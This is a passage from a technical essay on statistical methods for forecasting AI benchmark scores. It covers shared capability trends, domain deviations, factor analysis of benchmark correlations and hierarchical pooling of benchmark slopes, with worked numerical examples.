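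These constraints are enough when the forecaster assigns each benchmark to a single domain in advance. A model that lets each benchmark depend on several abilities has many more equivalent solutions. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, every benchmark depends on all four skills, and only 6% of the table has scores. Repeated runs produced different axes until the modellers added two assumptions. They required domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, with similar rules for other groups of people, and they expected each new release in a model family to improve on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some of the older models differently. Assigning benchmarks to domains by hand avoids this instability, but it requires debatable choices, such as whether a physics problem with a diagram belongs to science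 or to vision.

### Fitting in two stages or one

In two-stage fitting, the forecaster first estimates the models' abilities and then fits a trend to them, as Ho and colleagues did. One-stage fitting estimates the abilities, the benchmark parameters and the trend together. Two-stage fitting is easier to check, because the forecaster can look at the abilities before extrapolating and can try several trends without repeating the first stage. But the second stage usually treats the estimated abilities as if they were exact.

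Independent errors in the ability estimates do limited harm because they show up as scatter around the trend line and widen its interval. Errors shared by several models are worse. Suppose five record-setting models appear at half-year intervals and their true abilities rise by exactly 14 ECI points a year. Only the last two have good scores on a new benchmark, and the fit overestimates the benchmark's difficulty, so it overestimates both models' abilities by 3 points. The line through the five estimates then rises by 15.8 points a year. The slope's standard error is 0.6, a third of the actual error of 1.8, because most of the shared error steepens the line instead of adding scatter around it.

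METR's time-horizon analysis also has two stages. It fits a success curve to each model's results to find that model's time horizon, then regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises the method for not carrying the uncertainty from the first stage into the second, but notes that METR measures the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data.

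Bayesian forecasters can carry the uncertainty into the trend by fitting it many times, once for each plausible set of abilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for its forecasts. Epoch AI does something similar for its domain indices. It typically takes 1,000 plausible sets of benchmark parameters and resamples each model's scores ten times for each set, which gives 10,000 estimates of each ability. In the five-record example, some plausible sets would give the new benchmark a lower difficulty and the trend a lower slope. The spread of the slopes would then include much of the error that the single regression left out.

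A one-stage fit also lets the trend influence the ability estimates. Suppose a new model's few scores suggest an ECI of 158 with a standard deviation of 5, while the trend for its release date is 150 and models typically fall within 2 points of it. Weighting the two by their precision gives an estimate of 151. This is sensible if the few scores were lucky, but if the model is a real breakthrough, the estimate omits most of its lead over the trend. If more scores still suggest 158 and reduce the standard deviation to 1, the estimate rises to 156.

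The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the trend before estimating the abilities. The LessWrong reanalysis models ability as a function of release date plus a random term for each model, and compares a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit METR's recent data about equally well but give very different forecasts. One-stage fitting handles uncertainty better for a given shape, but it doesn't help choose the shape. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses the logarithm of model size instead of time to predict a general ability and several benchmark-specific ones.

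Economists have used one-stage models of this kind, called dynamic factor models, since the 1970s. A typical one relates monthly series such as employment, industrial production and sales to one or a few unobserved factors, and has an equation for how each factor changes over time. These models can handle missing observations, so they suit benchmark tables better than the matrix decomposition used in the Lee–Carter model.

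Educational testing provides a closer precedent. In *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) model a student's ability as the trend of the whole cohort plus the student's own deviation. To test the value of the shared trend, they simulated 150 students who each answered ten questions in each of 100 sessions, repeated the simulation 250 times, and compared their model with two that had no shared trend. One of these assumed that all students' abilities were equally changeable, and the other let changeability differ between students.

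| Model | Mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trend plus individual deviations | 0.216 | 96.0% | 1.79 |
| No shared trend, changeability varies by student | 0.260 | 90.1% | 1.80 |
| No shared trend, same changeability for all | 0.270 | 94.4% | 1.99 |

The shared trend reduced squared error by 17% to 20% and gave the narrowest intervals without losing coverage. However, the test favoured the model, because Lee and colleagues generated the data from its own equations and treated the difficulty of every question as known. Their model also gives all students the same loading on the trend. A benchmark forecaster has to estimate both loadings and difficulties from a table with far more missing scores, so the improvement could be smaller. For the overall frontier, a two-stage fit repeated over many plausible sets of abilities is probably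 good enough. One-stage fitting is more useful for domains with so few scores that their ability estimates depend heavily on the shared trend.

### Deviations that revert and deviations that wander

The forecaster still has to decide what happens to a domain that is currently ahead of or behind its trend. A common equation for the deviation is

u_d(next year) = φ · u_d(this year) + random shock

If φ is between 0 and 1, the deviation reverts, shrinking toward zero apart from new shocks. If φ is 1, the deviation wanders, so the best forecast is its current value and each shock has a permanent effect. Lee and colleagues let their students' deviations wander, while other researchers in educational testing have used reverting processes for ability.

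When the invented vision benchmark reached 40%, vision had a deviation of 0.4. The shared trend adds 1 logit a year to the score. If the deviation halves every year, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first year, which at a slope of 2 subtracts 0.4 logits from that year's gain.

| | Deviation in one year | Score in one year | Deviation in two years | Score in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverting (φ = 0.5) | 0.2 | 55% | 0.1 | 73% |
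| Wandering (φ = 1) | 0.4 | 64% | 0.4 | 83% |

The choice also affects the uncertainty. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of a wandering deviation reaches 0.6 after four years and keeps growing. With φ = 0.5, the deviation's standard deviation reaches 0.35 after four years and then hardly changes. On the vision benchmark, those four-year figures correspond to 1.2 and 0.7 logits.

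Reverting deviations keep the gap between two domains within bounds only if the domains have equal loadings. Mathematics has a loading of 1.5 and vision has one of 0.5, so the gap between their abilities widens by 1 unit for every unit the shared trend rises. After a shock, the gap returns to this widening path if the deviations revert. If they wander, it can settle above or below the path or move further away from it.

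Separate mortality forecasts for similar countries tend to drift apart indefinitely, because even a small difference in past rates of improvement keeps accumulating. Nan Li and Ronald Lee addressed this in 2005 by extending the Lee–Carter model to groups of populations. They gave all the populations the same trend and the same age-specific responses to it, and expected each population's own deviation to level off. The countries' forecast death rates then stay in proportion in the long run.

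Neighbouring countries share medical knowledge and living conditions, so it is reasonable to rule out endless divergence. Mathematics and vision have no comparable tie, so a benchmark forecaster has less reason to impose equal loadings. Deviations from the shared trend could plausibly revert if developers notice weak domains and put more effort into them. It is more plausible that deviations wander after a lasting technical change that favours one domain, as reasoning models seem to have favoured mathematics.

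A few years of data can rarely show which assumption is right. If φ is 0.9, about two thirds of a deviation remains after four years, which is hard to distinguish from a wandering deviation that happened to move back a little. A forecaster without a strong reason to prefer either assumption can forecast under both and average the probabilities. With equal weights, the expected score on the vision benchmark in a year would be about 60%.

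## Testing whether one shared trend is enough

The equation in the previous section has a single shared trend. Forecasters usually justify this by pointing out that benchmark scores correlate, meaning that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. But a forecast depends more on whether domains progress in step, and scores in two domains can correlate almost perfectly even when the domains don't.

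In the shared-trend equation, a domain's gain in any period is its loading times the rise in g(t), plus any change in its deviation. If the deviations don't change, the gains in different domains stay in the same proportion to one another, even if g speeds up. The table shows hypothetical gains in ability for four domains, with three possibilities for the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 if the shared trend speeds up | Year 2 if a second trend starts | Year 2 if only mathematics deviates |
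|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Science | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the shared trend speeds up, all four gains double and one trend still describes both years. If something speeds up mathematics and science together but doesn't affect coding and vision, the proportions between the gains change and the forecaster may need a second trend. If only mathematics speeds up, a deviation in mathematics is enough.

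Rank correlations can't distinguish between these cases. Ability rises in every domain in both years, so the frontier models rank in the same order in every domain, and every rank correlation is exactly 1.

### Why models released years apart correlate

Suppose abilities in mathematics and coding both rise by 1 unit a year. Individual models scatter around these trends with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently in each domain, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date is no more likely than others to be unusually good at coding. Among models released evenly over four years, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.94. The spread in release dates contributes a variance of 4²/12 = 1.33 to each ability and the scatter only 0.09, so the correlation is 1.33/1.42. Among models released within three months of each other, the correlation is about 0.05.

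Epoch AI describes the same effect in real data. METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks may well rank some of those models differently.

Adjusting for release date removes this effect. The forecaster regresses each benchmark's scores on release date and analyses the residuals, which measure how far each model is above or below the trend line for its date. In the example, the residuals for mathematics and coding are uncorrelated, which correctly shows that strength in one domain doesn't predict strength in the other among models of the same age.

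Date adjustment is much less useful for testing whether domains progress in step, because it removes most of the progress. Suppose a second trend starts in the second year, so that mathematics ability rises from 0 to 1 to 3 while coding ability rises from 0 to 1 to 2. A straight line fitted to each domain over time matches coding exactly and misses mathematics by at most 0.33. With a scatter of 0.3 between individual models, a forecaster could easily overlook what remains of the second trend.

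### Components, factors and random tables

Principal component analysis replaces the benchmarks with weighted sums of their scores. Analysts usually standardise each benchmark first, so that its scores have a variance of 1. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance when the squared weights add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of the components are the eigenvalues of the benchmarks' correlation matrix, and they add up to the number of benchmarks. For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

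Factor analysis divides each benchmark's variance into a part it shares with other benchmarks and a part of its own, which includes noise. If three benchmarks all have correlations of 0.64 with each other, a single factor with a loading of 0.8 on each reproduces these correlations, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. (These loadings connect factors to benchmarks and are not the domain loadings λ_d.) The factor accounts for 64% of the total variance and 100% of the variance the benchmarks share. The first principal component of the same data accounts for 76% of the total because it also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Published percentages are therefore comparable only if they are defined the same way.

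The analyst must decide how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, but in a small table even unrelated benchmarks produce such eigenvalues by chance. John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates thousands of random tables with the same number of rows and columns, or shuffles each column of the real table thousands of times, and calculates the eigenvalues of each resulting table. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. In one of Krakauer's tables, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The Kaiser criterion would keep the second component, but parallel analysis rejects it because the threshold from the shuffled tables was 1.92.

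Parallel analysis can miss a second factor when the first is very strong. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks from one leaderboard. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, which left 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. To pass, the second component would have needed almost two thirds of the remaining variance, so this result rules out a large second factor but not a small one.

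### The case for one trend

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks that each had at least five models in common with every other benchmark in the set. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (A methods note on the same page swaps the last two values, probably by mistake.) So model rankings on a coding benchmark match those on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as those on another coding benchmark. However, the correlations include the effect of release dates, and Epoch AI warns that many of them are based on only a few models.

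The general factor shrinks after adjustment but doesn't disappear. Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date, while Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters, using open models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Study | Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
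| Krakauer, 19 models | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, 96 configurations | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 19 tasks | Mean rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhu's drop of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, and the drop is 24.1 points when the data has one row per base model instead of one per effort setting. But in both Krakauer's data and Zhu's, parallel analysis gives exactly one factor before and after the adjustment. So models that are good at one thing for their age tend to be good at others, unlike in the invented example.

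Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what variation in benchmark scores remains after accounting for a general factor. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI filled in missing scores by averaging those of the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. The first principal component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest were consistent with noise.

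The second component has positive weights on tests of computer use and other agentic tasks, such as OSWorld, and negative weights on some visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values are all Claude models. The five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Both groups include models from mid-2024 and from 2025, so the component mostly separates two developers with different priorities. A component that separated old models from new ones would be better evidence for a second trend.

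A larger dataset supports a similar structure among open models. *AI Cartography* compares six structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. The preferred structure has a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, all uncorrelated. The paper tests each structure by predicting answers left out of the fit. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

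The preferred structure scored 0.95, and a single general factor scored 0.90. Six correlated factors scored only 0.73 even though they reproduced the correlations between questions somewhat better than the single factor did, which is a typical sign of overfitting. Six uncorrelated factors also scored 0.95, but they reproduced the correlations between questions worst of all.

The study then estimated how each factor changes with model size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, and this slope was very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, rose by 0.52 units, with a reliability of 0.57. The slopes of the other five factors were all between −0.08 and 0.13, with reliabilities below 0.4. Model size is an imperfect proxy for time, but it is one of the main things that have changed over time, and most of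 its effect goes through the general factor.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would dominate. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent one. One shared trend fits past scores in either case, but in the contingent world it would split into separate trends if developers stopped investing in some of the abilities.

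### The case for several trends

Parallel analysis gave Krakauer and Zhu only one factor, but the same method gave Kearns five in the original scores and six after adjusting for model size. The sixth was marginal, and Kearns kept five. One likely reason for the difference is that Kearns had many more models. Random eigenvalues move closer to 1 as a table gains rows, so smaller factors can pass the threshold, and the number found depends partly on the amount of data.

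The largest factor's share of variance also depends on the scale of the scores. With raw scores, Kearns's largest factor accounted for 72% of common variance. After a logit-type transformation, the two largest accounted for 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, the logit transformation instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. A high share on raw scores is therefore weak evidence for a single-trend model fit to logits.

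Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. He grouped the models by period and analysed four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval) in each.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, including the arrival of reasoning models. In the latest period, a second component seems to separate models that search through long chains of reasoning from models that rely on recall. He calls this component suggestive, because parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four benchmarks. GSM8K and MMLU were also close to saturation by then. When all the models score within a few points of each other, noise makes up more of the differences, so correlations fall even if a single ability determines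 performance.

The earlier decline is based on more models. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% in the first of these periods to 77% in the next, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this because there is hardly any trend within six months. But the first period lasted about a year, twice as long as the next, so general progress would have raised its correlations more. The decline could be real, but its size is uncertain.

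Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models trade one ability off against another, but the method would produce such a result even without such trade-offs. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero. Positive scores must then be offset by negative ones, which makes the correlations average about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of +0.53, which suggests that some benchmarks share more than the general factor.

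Zhu's prediction test gives better evidence that one number leaves out useful information. Of the 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*, four measure paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from either the average of the other 11 benchmarks or three factors summarising them. To prevent data leakage, he re-estimated the factors without the models whose scores he was predicting.

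Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores using the average and 81% using the three factors. Measured as a fraction of the variance of a benchmark's scores, the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). With four factors it fell by 0.058, and a fifth added almost nothing. The error on the eight other benchmarks also fell, by 0.048 on average.

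The result reversed with tree-based methods, which split the models into groups instead of fitting a line. Using three factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 with a random forest and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. These methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with only the average, and with 96 rows they probably overfitted the extra inputs. The linear result is more relevant to the shared-trend equation, which is also linear in logits. Still, the advantage of three factors in that result is small, and Zhu's analysis plan didn't specify in advance which method's result to rely on.

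The four-axis version of the ECI, from September 2026, shows a much larger gain. Its modellers included groups of people as test-takers, and people don't fit on the same single scale as models. Ordinary people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The modellers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

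- Fluid intelligence: abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: GPQA, FrontierMath, and chemistry and biology tests.
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro.
- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests, most of them nearly saturated.

Repeated fits to this sparse table produced consistent axes only when they used both assumptions described earlier, the ordering of the human groups and the expected improvement within model families. The human ordering alone wasn't enough, and fits with three axes were inconsistent even with both assumptions.

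The modellers compared the versions by estimating how well each would predict any single score if it were fitted without that score. For each version, they added up the logarithms of the probability densities it assigned to the actual scores, so a higher total is better.

| Version | Total relative to four axes with both assumptions |
|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 |
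| Four axes, human ordering only | −109 ± 17 |
| Four axes, neither assumption | −107 ± 18 |

The difference between one axis and several is far larger than the uncertainty. But this one-axis version had to fit the human groups and the puzzles on which people outperform models, which the modellers had added because they don't fit on one axis. Part of the gain from using several axes therefore comes from differences between people and models, and the gain should be smaller for a forecaster who follows only models.

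### When a second factor changes the forecast

Zhu's analysis and the four-axis index both predicted missing scores for models from the same period as the rest of their data. A second factor helps with this if it distinguishes between models of the same age. It can improve a forecast of the frontier only if it also changes over time differently from the first factor.

This follows from the shared-trend equation. If h(t) is a second trend and μ_d is the loading of domain d on it, then

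ability in domain d = λ_d · g(t) + μ_d · h(t) + u_d(t)

Suppose h rises and falls in proportion to g, so that h(t) = a + c · g(t). Substituting this gives

ability in domain d = (λ_d + c · μ_d) · g(t) + a · μ_d + u_d(t)

This is the one-trend equation with a different loading and a constant that the benchmark difficulties can absorb. If h doesn't change at all, c is 0 and the loading stays the same too. So a second trend is needed only if h speeds up, slows down or changes direction at different times from g.

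For example, a mathematics benchmark might have a frontier score of 20%, a slope of 2, and loadings of 1 on g and 0.5 on h. If g rises by 1 a year, it adds 2 logits a year to the score, and each unit increase in h adds 1 logit. The one-trend forecast for next year uses the benchmark's average yearly gain over the past four years.

| Path of h over the past four years | One-trend forecast | Two-trend forecast |
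|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 65% |
| Rises by 0.6 every year | 77% | 77% |
| No change for three years, then rises by 1 | 70% | 83% if h keeps rising at that rate, 65% if it stops |

The two models give different forecasts only when h has recently changed speed. Even then, the forecaster has to predict h from a single year of growth, and the one-trend forecast lies between the two possible outcomes. Adding the second trend is worthwhile if the forecaster has a reason to expect h to continue, such as a new training method that developers are still scaling up.

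By this standard, most of the extra factors don't yet justify a second trend. Claudiness varies more by developer than by release date, so it could help predict which company will hold the record on a computer-use benchmark but would hardly affect a forecast of the record itself. Of Zhu's three factors, the first was most strongly associated with release date, which explained about half of its variance. Once adjusted for date, the three factors roughly represent agentic work, academic knowledge and hard reasoning. Two of the three pairs still correlate at about 0.7, and Zhu's results don't establish that any of the factors follows a separate trend over time.

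The legacy axis of the four-axis index has no usable trend, because evaluators have not run its most typical benchmarks on models released after mid-2024. Frontier progress on the other three axes shows no sign of slowing, and it may have sped up on the agentic axis with the latest releases. If that faster pace continues while the other two axes keep their current pace, agentic tasks will need their own trend.

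ADeLe, a framework by Zhou and colleagues, avoids the problem of unstable axes by defining them in advance. It rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of natural science, usually from 0 to 5. A model's ability on one of these scales is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. Across 21 models, the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line in almost all of the ten groups of scales, with attention and search as the main exception. Lines with very different slopes can still follow one shared trend, since each group can have its own loading. These results therefore favour one trend, although the 21 models include no Claude models and the tests are text-only.

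A second trend is still plausible. In ADeLe's results, knowledge depends mostly on model size, while reasoning models have an additional advantage in quantitative and logical reasoning. Krakauer's tentative second component is consistent with this pattern. If developers increase reasoning effort faster than model size, scores in mathematics and science could rise faster than scores on tests of recall.

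The spread of a training method could have a similar effect. In *AI Cartography*, instruction tuning raised the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 1.82 units with a reliability of 0.99. Model size had almost no effect on that factor. If developers adopt such a method over two years, scores on the affected benchmarks rise faster during those years and then return to the shared trend. A forecaster who extrapolated the faster rate would predict too much progress.

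### Choosing the number of trends

A forecaster can start with one trend and add another only if the data pass the following steps.

1. **Prepare a table for the test.** Use corrected logits, one row per base model, and as few missing scores as possible. Leave out benchmarks on which most models are near the floor or ceiling, since noise lowers their correlations with everything else.

2. **Count the factors.** Run parallel analysis before and after date adjustment. If it finds several factors, check which benchmarks load on each one and whether the same groups appear when the fit starts from different values. If it finds only one, continue anyway, because it can miss small factors.

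3. **Compare the gains by domain.** Estimate each domain's frontier ability at yearly intervals on a common scale, with fixed benchmark slopes and difficulties, and check whether the gains keep the same proportions. Allow for error in the estimates. If each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15, the change between two successive yearly gains has a standard error of about 0.37. A gain that rises from 1.0 to 2.0 would then stand out, but a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 wouldn't.

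4. **Look for domains that depart together.** If only one domain changes speed, give it a deviation. If several do so at the same time, on benchmarks from more than one evaluator, fit a second trend to them. Assign the domains to it by hand if repeated fits disagree.

5. **Test both versions on later models.** Backtest both from several past dates and compare their errors. Randomly hidden scores are unsuitable here because they also reward factors that only distinguish models of the same age. Keep the second trend if it reduces the error from most of the starting dates. If it helps at only one of them, use a single trend and allow for larger domain deviations.

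## Pooling information across benchmarks

Every benchmark needs its own slope and difficulty, however many trends the model has. A benchmark with forty scores gives good estimates of both, but one released last month may have only three. No pooling estimates the new benchmark's slope from those three scores alone. Complete pooling gives every benchmark the same slope. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the benchmark's own estimate and the mean slope across all benchmarks.

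Complete pooling doesn't fit real benchmarks because their slopes differ. Epoch AI's slope for ARC-AGI, 0.21 per ECI point, is more than twice its slope for WeirdML, 0.08. Fitting each benchmark separately, with no pooling, allows for such differences, but a slope estimated from three noisy scores can easily be twice as steep as the true one.

### How much weight a benchmark's own scores get

Let a be the benchmark's own slope estimate and s its standard error. Suppose the true slopes of all benchmarks have a mean of α₀ and a standard deviation of τ. The forecaster needs a weight w for the formula

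pooled slope = w · a + (1 − w) · α₀

The benchmark's own estimate differs from its true slope by an error with variance s², and the mean α₀ differs from it by an amount with variance τ². If the two errors are independent, the expected squared error of the pooled slope is

w² · s² + (1 − w)² · τ²

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means w · s² = (1 − w) · τ². Solving for w gives

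w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If both errors follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the same weight. The weight falls as scores get noisier (larger s) and rises as benchmarks differ more from one another (larger τ).

Suppose a new benchmark's best score is 10%, and its slope, estimated from only a few scores, is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. Across all benchmarks, slopes have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weight on the new benchmark's own estimate is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0064) = 0.28, so the pooled slope is 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.12 = 0.14. The table shows the forecasts if the frontier gains 15 ECI points in a year. The last column gives the 80% range due to the typical slope error alone.

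| | Slope | Typical slope error | Gain in logits | Forecast score | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.20 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 69% | 32–91% |
| Complete pooling | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Partial pooling | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.1 | 48% | 29–68% |

Partial pooling has the smallest error and the narrowest range. Complete pooling assumes that all slopes are equal, so a forecaster who uses it would probably not report a range for the slope.

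If more scores reduce the standard error to 0.02 and the slope estimate stays at 0.20, the weight rises to 0.86. The pooled slope is then 0.19 and the forecast is 65%, with a range of 57% to 73%.

The forecaster also has to estimate τ. The variance of the estimated slopes is about τ² plus the average of s², because estimation error adds to the spread of the true slopes. If forty estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.07 and typical standard errors of 0.05, τ is √(0.0049 − 0.0025), or about 0.05. Mistakenly using 0.07 for τ would raise the new benchmark's weight from 0.28 to 0.43.

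The standard error s has to include all the noise in the scores. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated runs often vary more than they would if each answer were an independent draw, especially on agentic tests. If this extra variation doubled the error variance in the example, s would rise from 0.08 to 0.11, the weight would fall to 0.16, and the forecast would fall to 45%.

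### A prior for each level

The same method applies at every level of the model. Scores belong to benchmarks, benchmarks belong to domains, and the domains share a trend. Before seeing the scores, the forecaster gives the parameters at each level a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values. The priors below are in ECI points and are illustrative starting values, not published estimates.

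| Level | Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | One model's score on one benchmark | Beta distribution around the value on the S-curve |
| Models | Distance from the trend for the release date | Normal, mean 0, spread 3 |
| Benchmarks | Slope | Log-normal around 0.12, log spread 0.5 |
| Benchmarks | Difficulty | Normal, mean 15 above the frontier at the benchmark's release, spread 10 |
| Domains | Loading on the shared trend | Log-normal around 1, log spread 0.3 |
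| Domains | Yearly shock to the deviation | Normal, mean 0, spread 3 |
| Shared trend | Rise per year | Normal, mean 15, spread 10 |

A log-normal prior keeps slopes and loadings positive by giving their logarithms a normal distribution. A log spread of 0.5 puts about two thirds of the slopes within a factor of 1.65 of the typical slope. In a full hierarchical model, the spreads also have priors, called hyperpriors, so the model can estimate from the data how similar the benchmarks are.

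Drawing all slopes from one distribution also helps separate slopes from loadings, because the scores determine only their product. If scores on most mathematics benchmarks rise unusually fast, the model mainly raises the loading for mathematics. But with only three benchmarks in a domain, their average log slope can differ from the overall average by about 0.5/√3 = 0.29 by chance, so the loading is uncertain by roughly 30% no matter how precise the scores are.

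### What the Bayesian ECI pools

The Bayesian ECI from Epoch AI is a hierarchical model, but the hierarchy covers only part of the table above. Each score follows a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μ · k, (1 − μ) · k), with k = 1/(4 · s_b²) − 1

μ is the expected score, and s_b is the standard deviation of the benchmark's scores when the expected score is 50%. If s_b is 5 percentage points, k is 99 and scores vary as much as they would on a test with 100 independent questions. If s_b is 10 points, they vary as much as on a test with 25. Since a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, Epoch AI first changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.

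The priors apply to a raw scale, which Epoch AI converts to ECI points after the fit.

| Parameter | Prior | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of each model | Uniform from −50 to 50 | No |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform from −50 to 50 | No |
| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal around 1, with an estimated log spread | Yes |
| Noise of each benchmark | Log-normal around an estimated median, with an estimated log spread | Yes |

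The hyperpriors for the two log spreads and the median noise are all log-normal, with medians of 0.5 for each log spread and 10 percentage points for the median noise. All three have a log spread of 0.5, so they are fairly loose. The 95% prior range for the median noise, for example, is about 4 to 27 points.

Pooling slopes on a log scale changes the weights. For the new benchmark in the example, a standard error of 0.08 on a slope of 0.20 is about 0.4 in logs. If log slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5 between benchmarks, the weight on the benchmark's own slope is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.16) = 0.61. The pooled slope becomes 0.16 and the forecast rises from 48% to 56%. Part of the difference comes from assuming somewhat more variation between benchmarks, and the rest from treating errors as percentages of the slope. The log scale is probably better for slopes because they can't be negative.

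Epoch AI fits the model by drawing samples. Four chains each move through possible sets of parameters and visit plausible sets more often. Epoch AI accepts a fit only if it passes these checks:

- R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, is at most 1.01 for every parameter. Higher values mean that the chains disagree.
- The effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws the samples are worth, is at least 400 for every parameter.
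- There are no divergences, which are numerical errors that often mean a chain can't explore part of the distribution.

Abilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated, so the standard method needs about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI instead estimates the correlations in a short pilot run and uses them to guide the main run, which needs only 1,000 draws per chain. This speeds up the fit without changing the results.

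The model makes no assumptions about how ability or difficulty depends on release date, compute or developer, and it has no level for domains. A forecaster has to add a trend over time, domain loadings and deviations, and a distribution of difficulties for new benchmarks.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures how much ignoring dates increases forecast error. It predicts each period's results from earlier ones, either by averaging all of them equally or by repeating the latest one. Compared with averaging, repeating the latest result reduced the mean absolute error by about a third in yearly forecasts and a fifth in monthly ones. In the monthly forecasts, every method that modelled change over time, including simple linear extrapolation, did better still.

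### New benchmarks with scores near zero

Not pooling difficulty estimates across benchmarks matters most for new benchmarks, where models often get almost everything wrong. Ho and colleagues found much larger uncertainty for such benchmarks, and their fit probably overstated the benchmarks' difficulty.

Suppose a model with an ECI of 150 gets one question right on a new 100-question benchmark with a slope of 0.12. An expected score of 1% has a logit of −4.6, so the best estimate of the benchmark's difficulty is 4.6/0.12 = 38 points above the model's ability, or 188. But the model would also get exactly one question right 15% of the time if its expected score were 3%, and 16% of the time if it were 0.2%. The result therefore fits difficulties of 179 and 202 about equally well, and the plausible range extends 9 points below the best estimate and 14 points above it. If the model gets no questions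 right, the score sets a lower limit on the difficulty but no upper limit.

An uncertain slope skews the estimate further. For the same 1% score, a slope of 0.20 puts the difficulty 23 points above the model, and a slope of 0.08 puts it 57 points above. If plausible slopes have a log spread of 0.5 around 0.12, the average distance is 43 points, compared with 38 at a slope of 0.12.

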